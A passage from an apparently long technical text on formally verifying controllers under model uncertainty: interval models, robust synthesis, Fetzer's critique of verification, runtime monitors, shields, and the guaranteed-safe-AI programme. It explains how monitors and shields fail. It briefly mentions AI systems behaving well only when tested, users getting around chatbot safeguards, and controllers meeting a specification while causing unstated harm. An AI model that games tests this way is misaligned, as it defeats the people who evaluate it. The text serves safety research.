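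A program can solve these equations with a version of value iteration that finds the worst distribution for every pair in each round. When the controller's action is certain, a simple method finds this distribution. The program gives every successor its minimum probability, then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous successor until that successor reaches its maximum, then to the next most dangerous, and so on.

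For example, suppose three successors lead to harm with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the probabilities of reaching them lie in the ranges 0.1–0.3, 0.2–0.6 and 0.3–0.7. The minimums add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to assign. Raising the first successor's probability to its maximum of 0.3 uses 0.2 of this, and the other 0.2 raises the second's to 0.4. The maximum probability of harm is then $0.3\cdot0.9 + 0.4\cdot0.4 + 0.3\cdot0.1 = 0.46$. With point estimates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 instead of ranges, the probability of harm would be 0.38.

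In the two-door problem, the lowest accuracy is the worst case whatever the current lead, so the interval model gives the same worst-case values as the formula, 0.060 and 0.016.

In other problems, the calculation is too pessimistic. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*, point out that it can use different transition probabilities for the same environment state depending on the controller's memory node. They prove that the result is still a safe bound, but the real worst case may be better.

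Suppose a gate sends each parcel left with a fixed, unknown probability $r$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise sends it right. A controller succeeds if the first parcel goes left and the second goes right, and its memory node records which parcel is next. The success probability is $r(1-r)$, which is at least 0.24. In the product of the model and the controller, $r$ can take different values at different memory nodes. Taking $r=0.4$ for the first parcel and $r=0.6$ for the second gives a lower bound of $0.4\cdot0.4=0.16$. If the gate's behaviour can change between parcels, 0.16 is the true worst case.

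If a transition's probability range includes 0, nature can remove the transition, and the result can jump, as it did for the randomised two-node controller at $\varepsilon = 0$. Some methods therefore replace a lower limit of 0 with a tiny positive number. This is justified only if the engineer knows that the transition is possible.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the checking of linear temporal logic to interval MDPs and also finds that the check depends on whether the probability ranges may include 0. If they may, the check becomes a game against nature, and the automaton that follows the run must be one whose nondeterministic choices can be made without knowing what comes next.

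For a hidden-model POMDP with over 100,000 members in its family, checking the controller in every member and taking the worst result takes too long. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and their co-authors instead group members in which an action has the same effect in a given state. This lets them combine all the induced chains into one MDP, in which nature picks a group at each step. The tool PAYNT then searches this MDP for the worst member without checking each one, much as it searches a family of controllers.

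### Learning the ranges from data

An engineer who can observe the environment's states can learn an interval model by counting transitions. If action $a$ led from state $s$ to state $s'$ in 30 of 100 cases, the estimate is 0.3, and a method such as Clopper–Pearson gives a range around it. For every range to contain its true probability with an overall probability of at least $1-\delta$, the engineer divides $\delta$ by the number of unknown probabilities and allows each range that chance of being wrong.

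With Hoeffding's inequality and 99% confidence overall, this division makes each range only about 1.5 times as wide for 1,000 unknown probabilities as for one, given the same number of samples. The uneven spread of samples is a greater problem. A state-action pair that occurs only ten times would get a range of 0.78 on either side of the estimate, which rules out almost nothing, and a pair that never occurs would get a range of 0 to 1.

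*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) reduces this problem by using known relationships between the probabilities. In its example, a Mars rover receives commands through two unreliable channels with unknown reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. At each position, the probability of successful communication is $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the engineer knows $v_1$ and $v_2$. A range learned for this probability at one position therefore limits its possible values at others.

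Suppose the probability is $\theta_1$ at one position, and the data put it between 0.7 and 0.8. At a second position, the probability is the average of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the data put this average between 0.6 and 0.8. Then $\theta_2$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.9. That range also applies at a third position where the probability is $\theta_2$, even if the rover has never been there.

To compare the methods, they collected 100,000 runs of each test system and required 99.9% confidence. The table shows the resulting bounds on the value of the true system's best policy. This value is a probability for the rover and the aircraft, and an expected reward or cost for the other two systems.

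| System | Separate ranges | Ranges narrowed through shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, smallest version | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft, smallest version | 0.67 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Betting game, smallest version | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Glider, largest version | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76 |

For the rover, using a separate range for each transition probability could not rule out that the rover would always fail, even with data from 100,000 runs. With shared parameters, the same data gave the probability of failure to within 0.03, and the calculation took 115 seconds instead of 92. Finding the exact worst case over all permitted parameter values is NP-hard in general, so these bounds come from a simplification that converts the parameters' limits back into a narrower range for each transition. A more precise version did not finish on the rover within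 the two-hour limit.

Shared parameters can also help reveal a mistake in the model. Suppose the model assumes a single accuracy for a sensor, but tests put it between 0.92 and 0.98 when the hazard is on the left and between 0.70 and 0.80 when it is on the right. No single accuracy fits both ranges, a contradiction that would go unnoticed if the model used a separate range for each side. Schnitzer and colleagues show that, if the assumed relationships are correct, such a contradiction occurs with probability at most $\delta$, so it is strong evidence that the model is wrong.

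All of these systems are MDPs. An engineer can also use the ranges in the product with a finite-state controller, because the controller's probabilities are known exactly. But the counting requires data on states, and an agent in a POMDP records only observations, so the engineer needs test runs in which someone other than the agent records the true state, as in the sensor tests, where the tester knows where the hazard is.

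### Searching for controllers with a good worst case

A controller designed for one set of probabilities may perform badly under another. Robust synthesis looks for a controller whose worst-case performance is as good as possible. The methods below alternate between improving a controller and finding the environment in which it performs worst.

RFPG, the algorithm by Galesloot and colleagues for hidden-model POMDPs, starts with a randomised controller of a fixed size. PAYNT finds the POMDP in the family on which this controller performs worst. RFPG then adjusts the controller's probabilities in ten small steps, each in the direction that most improves its value on that POMDP, and calls PAYNT again. Improving the controller on one POMDP can make it worse on another, so its worst-case value does not rise steadily. RFPG keeps the controller with the best worst-case value it has found. That value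 is guaranteed for every POMDP in the family, though a better controller may exist.

In a small example, an agent crosses a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. Each controller designed for one place hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two. RFPG found a two-node controller that uses its memory to locate the obstacle. Its worst-case penalty corresponds to at most a 2% probability of hitting the obstacle.

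On a larger version with about 12,000 possible arrangements of obstacles, RFPG reached a worst-case value of −206 (higher is better). The best alternative, which optimised the average over ten randomly chosen arrangements treated as equally likely, reached −230. RFPG's advantage was largest for the family with the most members, about 131,000, where the best alternative achieved 64% of RFPG's value.

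Training on more members of the family did not always improve the score. On a problem called Avoid, RFPG scored 23% better when it trained on ten members than when it trained on all 1,600, even though both scores covered all 1,600. Each run was limited to one hour, and because the method finds only local optima, a larger family can lead it to a worse one.

*Pessimistic iterative planning* applies a similar idea to robust POMDPs with intervals. Each round has four steps.

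1. Compute a reasonable policy for one POMDP whose probabilities lie within the intervals.
2. Train a recurrent network to imitate this policy, and extract a controller from it.
3. Calculate the controller's worst case over all the intervals.
4. Find probabilities within the intervals that are especially bad for this controller, and use them as the POMDP for the next round.

In the last step, the probabilities must be the same for every memory node, so that they describe an ordinary POMDP. The method may never converge to a best controller, but the third step gives a valid bound for each controller the method produces.

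Galesloot and colleagues compared it with sequential convex programming, an earlier method in which the user specifies the memory structure in advance. The values are worst-case expected costs, so lower is better. No controller can beat the values in the last column, because they assume that the agent sees the full state.

| Problem | Earlier method, 3 nodes | Earlier method, 9 nodes | Pessimistic planning, up to 9 nodes (median) | Limit |
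|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 116.03 | 116.58 | 103.91 | 94.24 |
| Avoid | 20.07 | 29.51 | 18.29 | 18.05 |
| Evade | 37.97 | 39.78 | 37.95 | 31.19 |
| Intercept | 31.57 | 101.12 | 47.82 | 16.99 |

On Avoid, the new controllers are so close to the limit that they have little room to improve. On Intercept, the earlier method is better if the user happens to choose three nodes. Intercept requires the agent to gather information, but the policies that the network learns to imitate rarely do so, as in the 2021 extraction method.

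Training on the worst case was not always necessary. On Evade, networks trained on a single POMDP from within the intervals sometimes did as well. On Avoid, training only with the upper ends of the intervals gave slightly better results than training on the worst case, but other fixed choices of probabilities did very badly. A developer cannot tell in advance which choice will work.

Lexpop, the tool that extracts controllers from networks trained by reinforcement learning, also has a version for hidden-model POMDPs. This version keeps a list of the worst members found so far and trains the network on all of them. After each round, it extracts a controller, and PAYNT adds that controller's worst member to the list. Hudák and colleagues compared this version with RFPG, allowing one hour per run. Higher values are better.

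| Family | Members | States | RFPG | Lexpop (surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.24 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 12,000 | 380 | −205.05 | −218.29 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.42 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.79 | −86.86 |

RFPG is better on the two small models and Lexpop on the three large ones. On the drone problem, Lexpop's controllers succeed with probability 0.59 in the worst member, compared with 0.01 for RFPG. Part of this difference comes from memory, because Lexpop's drone controllers had ten memory nodes and RFPG's had one. RFPG's calculations cover the whole state space, and they were so slow on the drone and moving-obstacle models that the researchers had to limit RFPG to one node.

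Extraction is harder for families than for single models because the memory has to track both the hidden state and clues about which member is the real one. On avoid-large, the controllers fell further behind the network as the network improved. To find the cause, the researchers trained the same surrogate network without restricting its memory to a finite number of nodes, and it matched the original network. The loss therefore came from the limited memory, not the training.

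### The price of wider ranges

A wider range protects against more possible errors but makes the requirement harder to meet. In the two-door problem, the added difficulty can be measured by the number of extra sensor readings needed. The values in the table are based on 85% of the tests being correct each time and on Hoeffding's inequality with 99% confidence.

| Sensor tests | Lowest accuracy in the range | Smallest lead that passes | Worst-case error | Expected readings if the accuracy is 0.85 |
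|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.486 | None | – | – |
| 100 | 0.687 | 4 | 0.041 | 5.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.799 | 3 | 0.016 | 4.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.834 | 2 | 0.038 | 2.68 |

After 20 tests, the range includes an accuracy of 0.5, at which the readings contain no information. Any controller that always opens a door then has a worst-case error of at least 0.5, however much memory it has. The sensor may be good, but lowering this bound requires more test data rather than a better controller.

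With 100 tests or more, the developer can choose between testing the sensor further and making the agent more cautious. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tests saves about 1.56 readings per run. If a test takes the same resources as a reading, the readings saved offset the extra 9,000 tests after about 5,800 runs.

Lowering the confidence level also narrows the range. With 1,000 tests and 80% confidence, the controller with $k=2$ passes, and its worst-case error is 0.048. But up to one in five such test series would produce a range that does not contain the true accuracy.

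## What a guarantee says about behaviour outside the model

In the model, the two-door controller that waits for a lead of three readings opens the wrong door with probability 0.0055. Anyone who claims the same figure for a real machine relies on five premises:

1. The model's states and transitions cover everything that can happen in operation.
2. The machine's observations arise in the way the model describes.
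3. The machine runs the controller that passed the check.
4. The property expresses what people actually require.
5. The model checker computed the probability correctly.

Rounding or early stopping can make the computed probability wrong, and certificates help with such errors. A developer who checks an extracted controller but deploys the original network is running a different policy from the one checked, which deploying the extracted controller avoids. The premises about the environment, the observations and the requirement are harder to check, because nobody can confirm them by examining the model alone.

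### Three sensors with the same accuracy

A model checker proves that the error is 0.0055 if the premises hold. If any premise is false, the proof does not constrain the error, which may be far from 0.0055.

Suppose tests show that a sensor is right 85% of the time. The two-door model adds the assumption that each reading errs independently of earlier ones. But a sensor that takes one reading and keeps repeating it is also right 85% of the time, as is one that makes three mistakes in every twenty readings, at least six readings apart, and starts at a random point in this cycle. The table shows how often the agent opens the wrong door with each sensor.

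| Sensor's mistakes | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.15 | 0.0302 | 0.0055 |
| Repeats its first reading | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| At least six readings apart | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The repeating sensor's first reading alone determines which door the agent opens, whatever the required lead. When mistakes are widely spaced, correct readings always gain a lead of two or three before wrong ones can.

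If the sensor repeats itself in a fraction $r$ of runs and otherwise works as modelled, the error for $k=3$ is $0.0055(1-r) + 0.15r$, which exceeds the limit of 0.05 once $r$ is above about 0.31. For $k=2$, the error exceeds the limit once $r$ is above about 0.17. Longer leads hardly help, because the faulty runs alone push the error above 0.05 when $r$ is more than a third.

Stricter guarantees are more sensitive to faults outside the model. With a required lead of eight, the computed error is just under one in a million. If one run in a thousand has the fault, the real error is about 150 in a million. The real error stays below one in a million only if the fault occurs in fewer than one in 2.5 million runs.

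Widening the range for the sensor's accuracy does not represent a sensor that repeats its first reading. If the accuracy may be as low as 0.64, the worst-case error for $k=3$ is 0.15, which happens to equal the real error. For $k=6$, the same range gives a worst-case error of only 0.03, but the real error is still 0.15, so an engineer would wrongly conclude that a longer lead solves the problem. The repeating sensor's next reading is correct with probability 1 if the first was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A range that includes both values must run from 0 to 1, and the agent then always opens the wrong door in the worst case.

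The model needs a different structure, which the PRISM version can get from one extra Boolean variable. When the variable is true, the `read` command keeps the stored reading instead of drawing a new one. An engineer who does not know $r$ can treat the normal and the repeating sensor as two members of a hidden-model POMDP and take the worst case.

Both methods work only if someone thinks of the fault, and ordinary tests may not reveal it. If the tester restarts the sensor before each of 1,000 readings, the repeating sensor gives about 850 correct readings, as expected. Taking two readings after each restart would expose the fault. Independent readings disagree in 25.5% of pairs, so 20 pairs would all agree only about 0.3% of the time.

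Failure estimates for redundant equipment depend on the same assumption. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that if two components each fail with probability at most $1/n$, the probability that both fail is at most $1/n^2$, provided that their failures are independent. Two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would then both miss only one in a million. But if fog causes most of the misses and affects both detectors, they could both miss close to one in 1,000.

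### Observations with no table entry

A real sensor may also return a reading that the model does not list, such as a blank. The controller's table has no entry for it, but the program still has to do something. A program with the rule "if the reading is 'left', add one to the lead; otherwise, subtract one" would count every blank as "right".

If a quarter of readings are blank at random, the error for $k=3$ rises from 0.0055 to 0.079. If the sensor breaks and returns only blanks, the agent opens the left door after three blanks and is wrong half the time. A program that ignored blanks and read again would keep the error at 0.0055 when blanks are random, and would never open a door when the sensor is broken.

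A safer design adds an "anything else" observation to the table, with an action such as stopping and calling for help. The analyst does not need to know how often this observation will occur, because stopping never opens the wrong door. Unexpected readings therefore cannot make that error more likely, although they can make the agent less useful.

### Environments that change or respond

The hazard in the two-door model never moves. Suppose the real hazard changes sides with probability 0.1 after each reading. The $k=3$ controller then opens the wrong door with probability 0.12. No policy that always opens a door can get below 0.1, because the hazard may move after the last reading.

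*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds that a rarely used shortcut would be faster. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model includes no forklift traffic there because the robot has never encountered any.

The controller can itself lead the system into such gaps. Marzari and colleagues point out that a learned policy affects which states it encounters. Data from an older controller may therefore provide little information about the states a new one visits most.

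People can also change their behaviour in response to a controller. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such vehicles and become more aggressive around them, the safety record no longer predicts future performance. A model whose transition probabilities come from the same period would have the same problem.

One remedy is to replace the probabilities with an opponent's choices. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) supports models of this kind, called stochastic games, in which some players try to cause harm. The resulting guarantee holds whatever those players do within the model, but it may be too weak to use. If an opponent can move the hazard just before the agent opens a door, the agent can do no better than pick a door at random, which gives an error of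 0.5. The guarantee also does not cover moves that the model leaves out, such as placing a second hazard behind the other door.

### Harms that the property does not mention

Even with a perfect model, a controller can meet the property and fail to do what people wanted. If the property only limits the risk of opening the wrong door, an agent can meet it by reading forever and never opening a door. Also requiring the agent to open the safe door with probability at least 0.95 rules out that behaviour but leaves other gaps.

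Suppose the hazard is behind the left door in 96% of runs. A controller that always opens the right door, without taking a reading, succeeds with probability 0.96 and meets both requirements, but it fails whenever the hazard is on the right. If the left and right hazards threaten different people, one group has no protection, and this is not visible in the average. The analyst can prevent this by checking the limit separately for each starting state.

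Whether a controller meets a limit also depends on the period the limit covers. A machine with the $k=3$ controller opens the wrong door in 0.55% of runs, but over ten independent runs it does so at least once with probability 0.053. It therefore meets a limit of 0.05 per run but not a limit of 0.05 for ten runs.

Other harms may be missing from the formula. The delivery robot that must keep visiting two locations without hitting an obstacle could wait in front of a fire exit between visits and still meet its requirement. Searching for a controller can make such gaps worse, because the search program optimises the stated property without accounting for harms outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues report that researchers have observed this gap between specification and intention in existing AI systems.

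They would like specifications to refer to harm itself, but acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, to avoid relying on a single definition. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes limits on the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Such a limit needs a model of the world both with and without the system's actions.

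### Fetzer's argument

The gap between a mathematical object and a physical machine caused a bitter dispute in computer science. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" that nobody can prove that a program will perform correctly on a real computer. A year later, Barwise reviewed the argument and the replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*.

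Fetzer distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is an abstract object, so mathematicians can prove theorems about it. A program running on a computer is part of a physical system of causes and effects. People can learn about such a system only through experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that efforts to guarantee the performance of programs were fruitless and might do harm by creating false confidence.

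Ten researchers in the field accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man in a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), arguing that verification did not aim at absolute guarantees about physical hardware. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had claimed such guarantees. Fetzer also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

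Hoare wrote that pure deduction from a program's text could reveal all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". Barwise's article left out those four words, and the mathematician Richard Dudley complained. Barwise replied that an ellipsis marking the cut had been lost from earlier versions, and that "environment" was ambiguous. If it means the machine's physical surroundings, Fetzer's objection applies. If it means a mathematical description of them, the deduction is possible but only as useful as the description is accurate.

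Other critics argued that the gap was too small to matter. Bevier, Smith and Young, whose letter Barwise discusses, pointed out that a physical logic gate behaves very much like the Boolean function that describes it. In their view, denying any useful relation between the two would make physical science impossible.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation of the claim that it is impossible to prove that a real, running program meets its specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that the program meets it. This proof does not help an engineer, because a broken program would pass as well. The same applies to a property such as "the probability of opening the wrong door is at most 1".

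Barwise regarded program verification as applied mathematics, with the same limits. A theorem about a model is informative about a physical system to the extent that the model fits the system, and evidence for the fit usually comes from experience. He called forgetting the difference between the model and the system the "Fallacy of Identification". An engineer commits this fallacy by stating that a robot fails with probability 0.0055 when that probability was calculated for the model.

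Barwise thought that models of computers were usually good enough to trust, but models of users and surroundings were not. He wrote that many supposed program errors arise because the designers failed to anticipate how or where people would use the system, and he considered users much harder to model than the solar system. This problem especially affects controllers because, although a finite table is easy to implement faithfully, almost every probability in the induced Markov chain comes from the description of the environment.

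Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, defends verification on similar grounds. Newton's laws are also a mathematical model, and they were accurate enough for sending people to the Moon. On his reading, Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. How often verified systems fail, and which premises are responsible, remain empirical questions.

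### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The systems' developers had proved their implementations correct with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading code and running tests.

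| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A duplicated message could make the system carry out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Code between the verified part and its surroundings | 11 | The server crashed if only part of a request arrived |

None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, although the researchers looked there too during a search of more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, according to the same study. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented such bugs, and the failures came from false assumptions that the proofs relied on.

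Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate could replace newer data with older data, and a single lost message could prevent a server's users from ever seeing an update. Proving the algorithm correct could not reveal either problem, because neither can occur on a reliable network.

The 11 bugs in the connecting code and the bugs in the specifications and tools were in a small part of the software, typically a few hundred lines, that was assumed to be correct. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing program for this part that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Their sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. They also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

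Developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, still test it. According to Paulson, they test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to check that its specification describes what they intended.

The most direct test for a controller is to compare the predicted number of failures with the number observed in operation. If the two-door model is right, the $k=3$ controller should open the wrong door about 0.5 times in 100 runs, and the probability of four or more errors is about 0.2%. A repeating sensor would cause about 15 errors in 100 runs, so the comparison would quickly reveal it. Strict guarantees are the most fragile and also the hardest to test, because checking a predicted failure rate of one in a million takes millions of runs.

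### Monitors that look for departures from the model

An engineer can also look for signs of a false premise before anything fails by using a *runtime monitor*, which checks observations against the model while the system runs. Ammann includes such monitors in the programme's plans as an additional layer of defence.

In the two-door problem, detecting the repeating sensor requires changing the controller. With a normal sensor, the $k=3$ controller opens a door after three equal readings in 62% of runs, so three equal readings give the monitor little evidence of a fault. A modified controller could open a door only after the readings have disagreed at least once and one side leads by at least three. If the first 30 readings all agreed, it would stop and call for help.

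With a repeating sensor, this agent always stops without opening a door. With a normal sensor, it raises a false alarm in 0.8% of runs and averages about 8.4 readings instead of 4.24.

The test works less well for a slightly different fault, in which each later reading copies the first with probability 0.9 and is otherwise independent. The monitor raises an alarm in 56% of runs, but the agent still opens the wrong door in about 14%, compared with 15% without the monitor. When the first reading is wrong, the sensor usually produces a disagreement within 30 readings, which is enough to pass the test. Frequent alarms would eventually alert an engineer, but only after the agent had opened wrong doors.

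A monitor therefore depends on assumptions of its own. The departure from the model must show in the observations early enough for the system to react, and the test must suit the kind of fault that occurs. A hazard that moves after the last reading does not show in the observations. The system must also have a safe action available after an alarm. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop the way an agent in front of two closed doors can.

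Delgrange proposes a more ambitious version, in which the agent continually compares its model with the world and tracks how reliable the model is in each region. In the warehouse, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified because the robot has too little data about it, even if nobody had anticipated forklifts. The paper describes a research agenda, not a working system, and Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment.

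### Shields that block actions

A *shield* intervenes directly by preventing an agent from taking actions that are too risky. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer builds one from an MDP or stochastic game that contains only the features relevant to safety. For every state $s$ and action $a$, it computes the risk

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\, m(s'),$$

where $m(s')$ is the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The user sets a threshold, and the shield allows only actions whose risk does not exceed it. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is too risky.

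Because the calculation does not depend on the agent's policy, developers can retrain the network without rebuilding the shield. They no longer need to show that the deployed policy is the one they checked. But they must write a program that translates each observation into a state of the model, and a mistake in that program can make the shield evaluate the wrong state.

The threshold also limits only the risk of one action followed by the safest possible behaviour, so the total risk over many actions can exceed it. Suppose that a robot can drive fast, with a 0.04 probability of crashing on each trip, or slowly, with no risk. Driving fast once and slowly from then on has a total risk of 0.04, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows it. The calculation is the same on every later trip, so the shield allows fast driving each time. The probability of a crash within 15 fast trips is 0.46.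 To limit the total risk, the model would have to track the risk the robot has already taken.

Sometimes the risk of every available action exceeds the threshold. The pre-shield then allows only the least risky actions, so the agent can continue, but its risk still exceeds the threshold.

A shield also inherits any errors in its model. A shield for the two-door agent could not observe the hazard, so it would have to rely on the sensor readings. With a threshold of 0.05, it would allow the agent to open a door at a lead of two, where the risk in the model is 0.0302. If the sensor only repeats its first reading, the real risk is 0.15, but the shield would still allow the agent to open the door. Checking with a second sensor would help if that sensor did not share the fault.

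According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with discrete states. In larger environments, a neural network can learn a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, but that network must itself be verified. They write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate" the burden of verification.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

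Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee to advanced AI. Their proposal has three parts: a *world model*, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the two-door example, these are the POMDP, the formula and the model checker.

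The evidence can be a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. Where neither is possible, they accept an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate with more computation. They argue that, above some level of risk, developers should have to provide such evidence before deployment.

Their case rests largely on the limits of testing. Testers can find dangerous behaviour, but failing to find any proves little. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade once they had a better theoretical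 understanding.

The most demanding part of Dalrymple and colleagues' definition is that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. In the two-door example, this includes repeating sensors and moving hazards. For an AI system that writes software, gives advice and makes purchases, it includes the reactions of people, companies and other AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they argue against relying on tests for that reason. Such situations also make it harder to write a complete world model.

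One proposal for dealing with behaviour the model omits is to make the model cautious. A cautious model can include more possibilities than can really occur, and it can represent uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities. This protects against an omission only if the added possibilities include what was left out. If they are broad enough to include almost anything, the guarantee may become useless, for example when the model includes an opponent that can move the hazard at any time.

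Delgrange supports the general aim but doubts current methods. Many ways of verifying agents during learning require an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, and he writes that in open-ended settings "such assumptions collapse". Barwise's doubts about modelling users also apply, especially when the system talks to millions of people.

The disagreement is smaller for systems with clear boundaries. A firewall's behaviour depends on the messages it receives, and a model can allow every possible sequence of them. A model of how a conversation affects someone's life cannot list every outcome. Verification can still reduce risk there, for example by proving that the software keeps private data separate, but that proof covers only one source of harm.

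### Where the work stands in 2026

The largest publicly documented test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, which Dalrymple led at first, aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its further aim was to build support for a rule that powerful AI should operate only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies the AI's outputs before anyone uses them.

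The programme changed course in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI had advanced faster than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised AI for the project, because he thought general models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled the selection of that team, and Ammann writes that £18 million went to verification tools instead.

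ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page gives as a further reason that the original plan assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA considers falsified. Ammann, the new director, now thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely.

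Whether a complete world model is possible for a general AI system remains open, because none of these reasons is that someone tried to build one and failed. Verified software is an easier case because its developers can describe much of its environment precisely, though Chapar's developers still described the network incorrectly. The first physical projects are continuing to their planned end, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

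The tools should let large numbers of AI agents write proofs while a small, trusted program checks them. Ammann expects people will then have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because the proofs will no longer need their attention. The programme is therefore also funding ways to help people find hidden assumptions and cases that a specification doesn't cover.
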